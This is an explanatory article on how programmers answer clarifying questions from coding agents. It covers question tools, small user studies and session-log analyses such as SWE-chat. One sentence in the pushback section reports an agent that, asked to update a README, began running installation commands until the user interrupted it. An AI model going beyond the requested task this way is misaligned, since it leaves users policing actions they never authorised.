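# How programmers respond when coding assistants ask clarifying questions

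## Clarifying questions in programming and the replies they can get

A coding assistant is software that uses a language model to write or change programs on request. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks to get missing information about what the programmer wants. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on choosing which questions are worth asking, defines it in nearly the same way, as a request for the additional user input that the assistant needs to implement the intended behaviour. Clarifying questions usually arise from an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed to produce the program the person wants. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tests assistants on deliberately shortened bug reports, uses a fairly strict definition that counts information as missing if its absence would prevent an expert from creating a successful solution.

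Many assistants are now coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, with a person able to step in. OpenAI describes a cycle in which, at each step, the model either requests an action, such as listing a folder, or writes a message to the user. The surrounding software carries out any requested action and returns the result to the model. A message ends the cycle, and it may be a finished answer or a follow-up question. Questions are uncommon in practice. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code stops to ask in about 3% of turns in logs collected from open-source developers.

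### One request and its gaps

Suppose a programmer types "add caching to the user lookup". The program has a function that fetches a user's record from a database, and the programmer wants it to keep copies of recent results (a cache) so that repeated lookups skip the database. The request is clear enough that a colleague could start work on it at once, but it leaves at least four things unspecified.

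- How long may the program serve a copy before it fetches a fresh one? An hour spares the database a lot of work, but a user who changes an email address may see the old one for an hour.
- What should happen when the cache fails? The lookup can fall back to the database, which may then buckle under the full load, or it can return an error.
- Which calls should use the cache? A stale name on a profile page is a nuisance, whereas a stale permission in the login check could let a suspended user in.
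- Where should the copies live, in the memory of one running program or on a cache server that several programs share?

An agent can often settle the last of these by reading the code. If the project already uses a shared cache server elsewhere, it makes sense to use one here too. But the code doesn't reveal how much staleness the programmer will tolerate, so the agent can't settle expiry this way. *plan prompt (#9975)*, a change to the planning instructions in a copy of the code for OpenAI's agent Codex, makes this distinction explicit by telling the agent to ask early about preferences it can't discover by exploring. The code only partly settles coverage, since it shows which functions call the lookup but not which of them the programmer had in mind.

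### Guessing, stating an assumption, asking

The assistant can handle an unspecified cache expiry time in three ways. It can choose one hour without saying so, write the code and report that caching works. The programmer then learns about the one-hour expiry by reading the code or from a complaint. The assistant can also write the same code and state the assumption ("records expire after one hour; change the constant at the top of the file"), which lets the programmer correct the choice in one message if they read that line. Or it can ask before writing any code, which requires the programmer's attention and makes them wait.

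OpenAI recommends something close to the middle course for its own models. The sample prompt in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, tells the model to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions, deliver a working version, and end its turn with a request for clarification only when "truly blocked". OpenAI optimised that prompt against internal tests, and acknowledges in the guide that "more clarification may be desirable" in actual use. This makes sense because asking a question wastes a turn in a test where nobody can answer it.

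Whether asking pays depends on the reply as much as on the gap. Let *q* be the chance that a guess would be wrong, *L* the time needed to repair a wrong guess, *c* the time the question costs, and *r* the chance that the reply supplies the missing fact. If a useless reply leaves the assistant with the same guess as before, asking saves time on average when

*r* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant's guess is wrong 40% of the time, a wrong guess takes 15 minutes to repair, and asking a question takes two minutes. Guessing then loses six minutes on average, so asking is worthwhile only if more than one reply in three is usable. Most discussions of clarifying questions leave out *r*, the share of replies that are usable.

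### How the question reaches the programmer

The simplest way for an agent to ask a question is to end its turn with one in prose, which the programmer answers in their own words. Developers of several agents have added a tool that presents a short list of options instead. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how Claude Code got its version. Answering plain-text questions felt needlessly slow, so the team first attached questions to the step in which the agent presents a plan. This worked poorly because the model had to produce a plan and questions about it at the same time. Next they had the model write its questions in a fixed text format, but it kept adding sentences or dropping options. They settled on a separate tool that opens a dialog and blocks the agent until the user answers.

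According to Anthropic's documentation, each call to this tool contains one to four questions, with two to four options each. An application can add an "Other" choice for free text or let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply instead. GitHub (2026) introduced a similar tool in its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, along with a planning mode in which the agent asks about scope before it writes code. Questions do not always block the agent until the user answers. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a blog post about Codex, describes a key for skipping questions and a setting that removes the question tool from unattended runs.

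The format of a clarifying question affects the reply. When the assistant lists options such as "five minutes", "one hour" and "until the record changes", a programmer can answer fully with one keystroke, but can also easily pick an option without thinking about it.

### Eight kinds of reply

An assistant might ask, "How long may a cached record be served, and what should happen if the cache is down?" The table groups the possible replies into eight kinds, each with an invented example. This working classification is not a research finding.

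| Reply | Example | What the assistant has learned | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "Five minutes, and read from the database if the cache is down." | Both missing facts | Write the code |
| Terse answer | "5 min, db" | Probably both facts, in shorthand | Write the code and state how it read "db" |
| Partial answer | "Five minutes is fine." | The expiry time, nothing about failure | Use the answer; state an assumption about failure, or ask again if a mistake would be costly |
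| "You decide" | "Whatever you think is best." | Permission to choose, but no preference | Choose something conventional and easy to change, and report it |
| "I don't know" | "No idea, I didn't build this service." | This person lacks the fact | Search the code and documents, or ask about consequences the person can judge |
| New instruction | "Also rename the function to get_user." | A further wish; both gaps remain | Carry out the instruction and keep treating the gaps as open |
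| "Show me code first" | "Just write something and I'll look." | The person wants to react to a concrete version | Write a small version with its assumptions visible, then raise the question again beside it |
| No reply | (silence) | Nothing about the preference | Wait, or do only work that is easy to undo and record the assumption |

Some replies don't fit neatly into one row of the table. "That doesn't matter here", for example, has no row of its own. *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search* (2023) reports replies of that sort, and "I don't know", in two collections of answers that crowd workers wrote to a search engine's questions. An earlier simulator for search handled only yes-or-no questions, so it didn't account for these replies.

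"You decide" and "I don't know" are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses. A programmer who says "you decide" hands over authority, and some do this habitually. Baumann and colleagues describe a type of user who leaves tasks vague and delegates decisions to the agent. "I don't know" may instead mean the question was bad. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, points out that anyone can respond to "Can you provide more details?" but the response gives little guidance, while typical users cannot answer a question about the internal state of a cache manager. A question is answerable if the programmer has the answer or can easily get it. For the user lookup, the programmer may well be unable to answer "Which eviction policy do you want?" but able to answer "If someone changes their email address, how soon must everyone see it?"

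*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate a programmer and estimate how much less each question clarifies when the replies are vague. The simulated programmer answered in three styles drawn from the SWE-chat logs. Across six assistants, each question clarified 2.4 requirements on average when the programmer was precise, 0.55 when it was vague and 0.61 when it kept changing its mind. Part of the gap could come from session length, since most of the assistants questioned a vague user for longer, and late questions have fewer requirements left to clarify. Session length cannot explain the whole gap, however, because Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds whatever the style, and its average still fell from 3.5 requirements per question to 0.84. The experiment does not measure how many programmers reply vaguely.

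Silence and a change of subject also need separate treatment. *Toward Dialogue Modeling* (2019), a scheme for labelling questions and answers in conversation, gives one label to a response that engages with the question without supplying the information, and records no answer when there is no response. An assistant that receives a new instruction instead of an answer at least knows that the programmer is present and what they care about at that moment. Silence is harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a product-search system that asked its users questions, and the exit questionnaire listed fatigue, inability to answer and irrelevant questions among the possible reasons for stopping. An assistant that gets no reply cannot tell which of these applies, or whether the programmer has just stepped away.

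If a programmer doesn't reply, the software can still produce what looks like an answer. Claude Code has an optional timeout for its question dialog, after which the agent adopts whichever option is selected, according to Classmethod's technical blog post *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. Anthropic has since changed the dialogs to wait by default. In a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user reported that the question tool timed out with a half-typed answer in the box. The Codex planning instructions are more transparent about unanswered questions, since the agent proceeds with the option it recommended and records it as an assumption. Anyone counting replies in session logs has to separate users' choices from options adopted automatically after a timeout.

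### Programmers played by a language model

Much of the research on clarifying questions replaces programmers with a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the programmer in a test or in training. The simulator usually works from a full specification of the task that the assistant cannot see. For the caching request, this might read "records expire after five minutes; on cache failure, read from the database; the login check must not use the cache". The assistant receives only "add caching to the user lookup". If it asks about expiry, the simulator finds the relevant line and replies "five minutes". The hidden specification can be far longer than this. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the opening request averages 13 tokens (word fragments) and the document behind it averages 193 separate requirements.

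Baumann and colleagues note that live user studies are expensive and limited in scope, and Chen and colleagues chose a simulator because it allows large experiments with much less time and effort than human participants would need. Researchers can also reset a simulator as often as they like, whereas a programmer who has explained the expiry time once is no longer a fresh subject for the next assistant. *ClarEval* (2026) takes repeatability furthest by using replies from a fixed script, so that every assistant faces the same user. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a second model checks each reply against the complete requirements before the coding agent receives it. Researchers can also score an assistant's questions against the stored specification, because they know in advance what a good question should uncover.

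These safeguards make the replies more like those in the top row of the table. A cooperative simulator answers every relevant question truthfully from the stored specification, and the assistant loses nothing by asking. This sets *r* to 1 and *c* to 0 in the inequality above, so any question about a doubtful point is worth asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say they built their simulator to supply information, not to imitate real users, and that it may be more cooperative than real people. When a detail is missing from both the shortened bug report and the full one, the simulator replies "I don't have that information", which sounds like a programmer's "I don't know" but reflects only what is in the text.

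This design is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use an answer once it has one, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what questions will achieve with people. In a stored specification, every preference exists before the assistant asks about it, whereas a programmer who wants to see code first may not have formed one yet.

The two questions to answer from the evidence are therefore how often real programmers with work to finish give each kind of reply, and whether assistants tested and trained on simulated replies suit the people who use them.

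## Experiments in which programmers answered an assistant's questions

Researchers have put a tool's clarifying questions to real programmers in at least six small experiments, with between 6 and 15 participants each. The earliest concern search tools, and the later ones concern code generation. They differ a good deal in how the programmer came by an answer. In one study the developers were doing their own work. In the other five the researchers supplied a task, and sometimes they supplied the answer along with it. (Two further tests with people, a 33-person study of a trained agent and ratings of a fine-tuned question writer, evaluate particular training methods.)

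### Questions in search tools

A short code search query can leave out as much as a short request to an assistant. *Generating Clarifying Questions for Query Refinement in Source Code Search* (Eberhart and McMillan, 2022) presents ZaCQ, a tool that asks about the missing part. Given the query "convert integer to text", ZaCQ goes through the 50 Java functions that the search engine returned, extracts phrases such as "convert int to string value" from their names and comments, and finds a point on which the functions differ. It then fills in a template to ask "What kind of value are you interested in converting int to?" and offers float, datetime, string and null as options. In this example, choosing "string" moved the first relevant function from tenth place to first.

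Twelve Java programmers used the tool on eight assigned tasks. One task was to find code that would help them build a sketching application. The search bar had ZaCQ's question below it on half of the tasks and a list of suggested keywords on the other half. The programmers could ignore either one and type a new query.

Programmers mostly ignored the assistant's suggestions, selecting no option in two-thirds of the 237 searches. Questions drew more clicks than keywords, about 0.37 per query compared with 0.19. But four of the 12 participants refined only one query by selecting an option during the whole study, and one participant said afterwards that they "often didn't even read" the suggestions because they were used to rewriting queries by hand.

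Eberhart and McMillan associate the questions with shorter searches, but this holds only for searches in which the programmer clicked an option. Among these, the 49 refined by a question were shorter than the 35 refined by a keyword. Programmers chose when to click, and they tended to do so in longer searches, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty from the start. Across all searches, neither the time taken nor the programmers' confidence in what they found differed significantly between questions and keywords.

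The same paper contains an early simulated user, which picked an option attached to a relevant function whenever the tool offered one and otherwise replied that none applied. With this user, a single question raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.59 to 0.77. This measure averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a score of 1 means that a relevant result always comes first. The simulation estimates how much an answer helps, but the human participants usually did not answer.

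For *Using Clarification Questions to Improve Software Developers' Web Search*, Imran and Damevski (2022) had four professional developers and two novices use a browser plugin during their regular work for at least two days. When a Google query seemed incomplete, the plugin opened a window beside the results with one of 16 stock questions, such as "Which operating system are you using?", and usually some common answers. The developer could add an answer to the query or click "Question is Not Relevant". If the developer updated the query, the plugin then asked whether the question had been useful.

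Across 103 queries, the developers treated 77 of the questions as relevant. They voted 42 of those useful and 13 not useful, and did not vote on the other 22. The usefulness rate is 76% among relevant questions that received a vote, 52% if the irrelevant questions count as failures, and 41% if the missing votes do too. One professional skipped the vote on nine of 13 questions. This suggests how people treat an extra window when they have work to do, although skipping a vote is not the same as skipping a clarifying question. The most experienced participant voted only two of six questions useful, and explained that they already knew what to search for. The other four interviewees said they would use the plugin in their daily work.

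A third search tool provides some evidence about people who don't know the answer to the tool's question. *Answering Uncertain, Under-Specified API Queries Assisted by Knowledge-Aware Human-AI Dialogue* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces KAHAID, which helps a developer find the right API (here, a ready-made function in Java's standard library). When asked how to get the current working directory, KAHAID first offers several actions, such as returning a path or returning a file system. If the developer chooses to return a path, it asks whether they want an object or a string, and then whether the string should be absolute or canonical.

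Six developers used KAHAID and six used ZaCQ, all on the same eight Stack Overflow questions. They rated the experience from 0 to 2 on several scales. KAHAID users gave its options a satisfied rating for "inspiration" 20.83% more often, which matches a difference of ten ratings out of 48 per group. On the working-directory question, ZaCQ asked only a yes-or-no question about whether the developer meant the default file system. KAHAID's list included an approach using a "path object", and five of its six users chose it and gave the top rating. Participants wrote that the options had shown them solutions they hadn't known about, so a list of options can evidently help someone who couldn't have answered the question unaided. However, some awkwardly worded questions took longer to understand.

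However, the experiment made that easier than it would be at work. The tool told participants when they had reached the expected function, and otherwise encouraged them to try again for up to five minutes. They could therefore find it by elimination, whereas a developer at work has nobody to confirm that an option was right.

### Written answers about code

When a model writes the program, a programmer's answer can change what the program does. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looks for ambiguity by having a model write several programs for the same request and running them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous, and the model compares the programs and writes questions about the differences. For "write a function to sort a list of elements", it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending.

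This check, run with GPT-4, flagged 140 of the 427 short Python exercises in the MBPP-sanitized benchmark. Ten students, researchers and industry developers answered the questions in writing, with three people per exercise. The exercises averaged 2.85 questions each, so each participant answered about 120. Mu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model supplying the answers. The table gives the share of exercises on which GPT-4's program passed every test. The extended version of the benchmark has about 100 tests per exercise, compared with three in the original.

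| Source of the answers | Original tests | Extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 70.96% | 51.52% |
| Language model | 78.69% | 58.47% |
| People | 80.80% | 60.19% |

Simulated answers produced about four-fifths of the gain that human answers did. On the original tests, the difference was roughly nine exercises out of 427. Mu and colleagues conclude that their simulated user is a good proxy for real users.

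That conclusion depends on what the human participants were given. Each questionnaire contained the request, the questions and a set of unit tests, which are small checks that give an input and its expected output. The researchers told participants to answer from this material, and the simulated user also received the tests. If a test shows the list [3, 1, 2] becoming [1, 2, 3], a person and a model can both get the answer to "ascending or descending?" from it. The close agreement is good evidence that a language model can read tests nearly as well as a programmer can, but it is weak evidence about programmers who have a rough idea of what they want and no tests.

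A second problem with the left-hand column is that the unit tests on the questionnaire appear to be the ones that later decided whether the program passed, so a careful answer could give the model some of the criteria for passing. The gain on the extended tests is more convincing because most of those tests were not on the questionnaire.

### Tests to accept or reject

Programmers who answer a question in writing only find out later whether the model interpreted their answer correctly. TiCoder, the system described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), instead asks them to accept or reject a test. It generates several candidate programs and several tests, and might show the programmer a test stating that the function returns true for the text "aa_bb_cc". It then discards every program that conflicts with the programmer's answer.

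TiCoder chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *p* of the remaining candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

A test that two candidates pass and three fail scores 0.67, and it removes at least two candidates whichever way the programmer answers. A test that all five pass scores 0, because accepting it would remove nothing.

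Fifteen participants, some from Microsoft and some doctoral students, each completed three tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five that the researchers had prepared. One assistant showed all five programs without asking anything. Another began by asking participants to judge two tests. The third showed the inputs from those tests and asked participants to supply the expected outputs. Everyone used all three assistants, on different tasks and in varying order.

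Participants succeeded 40% of the time without questions, 84% when they gave verdicts and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the improvement from verdicts was statistically significant. Both kinds of question reduced self-reported mental workload from 45 points out of 100 to less than 30, and neither significantly changed the time taken. Some of the improvement in accuracy follows directly from the set-up. Correct answers removed one or two wrong programs, leaving only three or four to inspect, and participants who answered questions also had two relevant test cases to run.

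Some participants answered TiCoder's questions incorrectly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test proposing 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. They misapplied the task description, which was on their screens. TiCoder then discarded the correct program because its output didn't match their answer. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that such a tool needs a way to skip a question.

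They also suspect that people might have accepted an answer of 3 if the tool had proposed it. That is plausible, but on another task, where both proposed tests were wrong, every participant who was asked to judge them rejected them.

In a larger evaluation, Fakhoury and colleagues answered each question by running the test on the benchmark's correct solution instead of asking a programmer. Accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions. Answers produced this way never contain the missing-number mistake, so this figure is best read as an upper limit on what the method could achieve with people.

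### Design decisions put to the programmer

Unlike sorting a list or finding a missing number, many decisions in a larger program have no right answer until somebody makes them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor extension that raises such decisions before the agent writes the feature. The programmer types a goal, and Aporia shows yes-or-no questions five at a time, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" for a conference website. Clicking on a question shows the arguments for each answer, with links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment to a yes or no, dismiss the question, or enter a decision that Aporia didn't raise. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank, and an agent turns each one into tests.

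Fourteen programmers, six of them professional engineers, spent 25 minutes adding a feature with Aporia and another 25 adding a different feature with Claude Code. Both tools used the same underlying model, and the researchers balanced the order of tools and tasks. One task was to control who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other was to list and rank eligible reviewers. The instructions were two sentences long and let the participant decide the policy.

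People using Aporia made 13.5 times as many decisions in reply to questions as people using Claude Code, which is unsurprising because Claude Code asks questions only occasionally. More interestingly, they made about three times as many decisions overall, including those they volunteered. Kasibatla and colleagues had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand, which they acknowledge took some judgement.

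After each task, participants described the rules their program enforced, without being able to look at it, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. For instance, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open a paper's PDF. On average, 4.7% of the rules participants described contradicted the code after they used Aporia, compared with 12.1% after Claude Code. Using a statistical model that adjusts for task and order, the researchers estimated a larger reduction, of 79%. Seven participants began to voice doubts about their design while filling in the survey on Claude Code, and the researchers saw nothing similar after Aporia.

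This result can't be attributed to the questions alone, because Aporia also gave people the Decision Bank, a list that many used to review what they had decided. They rated it slightly higher than the questions, at 4.4 out of 5 against 4.1. Giving Claude Code's users the same list would better isolate the effect of the questions.

Nine participants said that Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered. Four found some of its questions irrelevant, and one of them complained that questions were "too detailed" or "too obvious". The answers also varied in quality. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" at times, and entered a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the program stored no data on mentoring or funding. Another was inclined to answer no to a question about limiting reviewers, then saw that the code already set a limit of three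 and accepted that limit.

Unlike a simulator with a stored specification, this last participant settled on a preference while answering, and the material attached to the question influenced it. Whether that influence is good depends on the code, since an existing limit may reflect a considered policy or just a number somebody typed in years ago.

### How much effort each form demands

The six studies used different tasks and measures, so their results do not support a ranking of question forms, but they give a fair idea of what each form requires of the programmer and what can go wrong with the reply.

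| Form of question | What the programmer has to do | Replies in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Open text (Mu and colleagues) | Put the answer into words | Answers that raised GPT-4's pass rate by about 9 points, with the tests in view |
| Options to click (Eberhart and McMillan) | Read a short list and choose, or carry on searching | No selection in two-thirds of searches |
| Test to accept or reject (Fakhoury and colleagues) | Check one proposed result | Correct verdicts even where the proposed result was wrong |
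| Test to complete (Fakhoury and colleagues) | Work out the result unaided | Half wrong on one unusual case |
| Yes-or-no design decision (Kasibatla and colleagues) | Weigh a choice, with an optional comment | Many more decisions, some made without much thought |

Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy. The same people clicked on ZaCQ's questions more often than on keywords. TiCoder's participants made fewer mistakes when they judged a result than when they produced one. Early versions of Aporia made people write a reply to every question, but pilot users found this too demanding, so the researchers switched to yes-or-no answers with optional comments. Showing many questions at once also overwhelmed pilot users, and showing too few left them idle.

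So programmers seem to cope better when they have less to produce, but an easy reply can only be as good as the choices on offer. For the caching request, a programmer asked "How long may a record be out of date?" might say one minute. Asked "Should records expire after five minutes?", the same programmer might well say yes, because five minutes sounds reasonable. The second question is quicker to answer, but it relies on the assistant to propose a suitable figure. Programmers can reduce this risk by adding a free-text comment. In the Aporia study's example, a programmer who wants reviewers and authors hidden from each other is asked about only one direction and has to add the other in a comment.

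Differences between the baselines can explain the differing results on workload. TiCoder's questions reduced mental workload compared with reading five programs to find the correct one. Aporia's questions made no significant difference compared with Claude Code, which settled most details without asking. Answering questions can easily take less effort than checking code carefully, but if programmers would otherwise trust the agent, the benefit has to come later, through fewer surprises, and a 25-minute task leaves little time for that. Participants wanted Aporia's approach for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and a conventional agent for small edits with a clear goal.

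### Participants who were handed the answer

The main objection to these experiments is about where the answers came from. Participants in the ClarifyGPT evaluation could see the tests, which put them in nearly the same position as a cooperative simulator. Because they could find most of the answers in the tests, the study cannot show how often programmers don't know the answer.

TiCoder's study has the same limitation, though it is less obvious. The original benchmark text for one exercise refers to "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which leaves it unclear whether three sequences would count. The researchers resolved this ambiguity by giving participants a description that specified two sequences and a single underscore. They also encouraged participants to ask about the instructions, because they wanted to approximate a user who clearly understands the goal. This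 is a sensible way to find out whether tests help people select correct code, but the wrong answers came from people who had been told what the function should do. A programmer with a vaguer goal could easily give more wrong answers.

The remaining studies required participants to supply more themselves. KAHAID's users received a question without its answer, but the tool confirmed when they had succeeded. ZaCQ's users were given a scenario and judged for themselves what would help. Aporia's participants had a feature to build and no official policy to look up, which makes it the best of the code-generation studies for observing how people form a preference. But they had no stake in the conference website they were working on. If they were unsure whether reviewers should see authors' names, they could pick either answer, because there was no client who might have wanted the other. The experiment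 measured how well participants understood their choices.

Only the browser plugin dealt with needs that developers brought from their own work. But many of its stock questions were about facts a developer usually knows or can look up in seconds, such as the operating system, the browser or the version of a program. Such questions provide little evidence of how people respond when an assistant asks for a decision they haven't made.

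Being paid and observed also makes participants more likely to reply. Fakhoury and colleagues paid participants $15 for a session of about 45 minutes, and Kasibatla and colleagues gave a $35 gift card for about 90 minutes. People paid to try a tool that asks questions have little reason to ignore them, especially with a researcher on the video call. In the ClarifyGPT evaluation, answering the questions was the participants' only task. A developer trying to fix a fault before a release has no such obligation to answer. ZaCQ's programmers were also hired for the study, but they didn't use the options in most searches, apparently because typing another query was just as easy. Programmers using coding agents can usually do something similar by typing a new instruction instead of an answer.

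## Programmers observed at work with coding agents

SWE-chat is a collection of logs from developers using coding agents on their own projects. Its second version, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 public GitHub repositories. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves each session's transcript alongside the code it produced, and publishing the result. Baumann and colleagues count 589 users. About 69% of the sessions involve Claude Code.

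Their figures on questions and objections cover only the Claude Code sessions. A turn starts with a user's prompt and ends with the agent's response. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, and they pushed back in about 46% of their prompts. The ranges cover three ways of working, from sessions in which the person wrote all the committed code to sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of it. It is surprising that the agent asked no more often when it wrote nearly all the code, since it had more decisions to make.

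Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents are becoming autonomous faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance, so users have to compensate by supervising them. Whether more questions from the agents would have prevented much of the pushback depends on what users objected to.

### What counts as pushback

The logs record interruptions directly, but pushback has to be inferred from the prompts. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified each prompt into one of four categories, using the preceding conversation as context. A correction supplies missing context, points out a mistake or changes the direction of the work. A rejection refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead. A failure report tells the agent that something is broken. Any other prompt counts as ordinary progress.

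For the caching request, all of these replies would be pushback:

- "I meant five minutes, not an hour."
- "The tests are failing."
- "Actually, forget the cache and speed up the query."

Asking about expiry would probably have prevented the first case but would not have helped with the second, and the third programmer may have changed their mind only after seeing how much code a cache needed. The 46% figure includes all three kinds, as well as cases in which the original request was clear. In one published example, a user asked the agent to update a README file, interrupted it when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word.

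The published pushback rate is also imprecise. Two of the researchers agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 85 of 90 cases, but the model that labeled the dataset matched the final human labels in only 79 of 100. GPT-5.4 matched 83 but cost too much to run on every prompt. If the 21% error rate holds across the dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if all the errors are false alarms, to about 67%, if they are all misses. There are probably errors of both kinds, which would put the true rate closer to the published figure, but Baumann and colleagues caution against taking the labels at face value.

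Pushback also varies a lot with the kind of work. It was 74% in one cluster of prompts about user interfaces. People can judge a page layout at a glance, so they may often answer questions about layout with "show me code first."

Some interruptions are replies to the agent. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it edits anything. The tool call that presents the plan makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but it is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. These users saw a proposal and redirected the agent before it changed any code, which amounts to answering no to "Shall I go ahead?"

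### Expert nitpickers, vague requesters and mind changers

Baumann and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to classify each session by how the user behaved, based on a timeline of the session. The options were three named types and "other".

| Type | Behaviour in the session | How this user might handle the caching request |
|---|---|---|
| Expert nitpicker | Keeps a stable goal and corrects the details precisely | "Use the shared cache client, and don't cache permissions." |
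| Vague requester | Gives a broad goal and leaves the decisions to the agent | "Make the user lookup faster." |
| Mind changer | Changes or reverses the goal partway through | "Drop the cache. Let's preload the users instead." |

Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even when the agent wrote nearly all the code. They accounted for 36.7% of those sessions. Mind changers made up 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others. The labels are approximate, since two researchers agreed on 71 of 90 sessions and the model matched their final labels in 69 of 100.

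The types describe sessions better than people. When each user is assigned their most common type, it matches 74.5% of their sessions on average. The same developer may be exacting about a database change but happy to delegate a test script. An assistant that permanently classifies someone as "vague" will therefore often be wrong about them in later sessions.

The "vague requester" label has a more serious problem as a guide to how people answer questions. GPT-5.4 was instructed to give it to users whose messages are mostly short commands, confirmations or choices from a list. A programmer who fully answers every dialog with one keystroke can therefore get the same label as one who has no idea what they want.

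This matters for the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who modelled their simulated programmers on these types and refined them using the recorded sessions. The simulated vague user is a reasonable test of how an assistant handles poor answers. But we can't use the number of vague requesters in SWE-chat to estimate how many real users give poor answers, because some of those requesters may just type very little.

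A small observational study also suggests that brevity and vagueness are different things. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application for managing golf tournaments. The researchers classified the developers' 380 prompts by content. Four developers stood out for spelling out data values, states and rules, which they did in 30% of their prompts, but they also sent very short commands such as "go", "stop" or "retry" in about 20%. A simulated user who is always terse or always detailed would not reproduce this mix.

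Qiao and colleagues used Copilot's messages only to interpret the prompts and did not code them separately, so the study has no count of questions or answers. However, it suggests that programmers may struggle to answer questions about code they haven't read. One participant passed 112 of the 136 tests, more than most of the others, but could not explain the solution and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This person could probably have told an agent what the tournament page should do, since every participant had a written description of it, but would have found it much harder to say how the existing code saved a tournament.

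### Two estimates of how often Claude Code asks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude Code's developer, Anthropic, found many more questions than SWE-chat did. It compared questions with interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than people interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted, according to a reposted summary of the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. In SWE-chat, by contrast, interruptions outnumber questions.

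| | SWE-chat, second version | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 589 developers who chose to publish their logs | Claude Code's users in general |
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Median length of a turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Share of turns interrupted | 3.5–5.2% | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
| Questions compared with interruptions | Fewer | More, especially on complex tasks |

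Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as a question. Baumann and colleagues illustrate an agent's request for clarification with a call to Claude Code's question dialog, and they appear to count only such calls. The dataset contains 8,601 of them, just under four per 100 prompts, which is reasonably close to the reported rate. If they do count only these calls, they leave out questions that the agent writes as ordinary text at the end of its message.

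Anthropic used a broader approach, in which Claude read completed turns and identified why the agent had stopped. The most common reasons were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Only the first and third of these, 48% of the stops, are clearly clarifying questions in the sense used here. A request for a password asks for missing information, but not about what the programmer wants. Counting only clarifying questions would cut Anthropic's total roughly in half, before excluding those asked in ordinary text.

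The studies also divide sessions into turns differently. Anthropic's turns end when the agent asks a question, whereas in SWE-chat the dialog appears in the middle of a turn and the agent continues once it has the answer. If a user sends 100 prompts and the agent opens three dialogs while working on one of them, one turn in 100 contains a question by SWE-chat's method, while three turns in 103 end with one by Anthropic's. The difference is noticeable only if questions cluster, which they may well do when an agent is planning a large change.

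How often agents ask questions also depends on the task. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Requests to understand existing code are the most common specific kind of prompt in the dataset, at 18.2%, and they leave few preferences to ask about. The overall average is therefore lower than the rate on the tasks where clarification is most useful. The two-to-one result in Anthropic's study, however, applies only to the most complex tasks.

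The difference in users is harder to assess. SWE-chat's contributors are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. People who know their code well may give the agent less reason to ask. Anthropic's users are a much larger and more varied group. A later Anthropic report covers about 235,000 people and examines whether those without formal coding experience can direct an agent successfully. But experience can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often than new ones. If SWE-chat just had more experienced users, its interruption rate should be closer to 9% than to 4.5%. SWE-chat's shorter turns may be part of the reason, since they leave less time for either side to stop the work.

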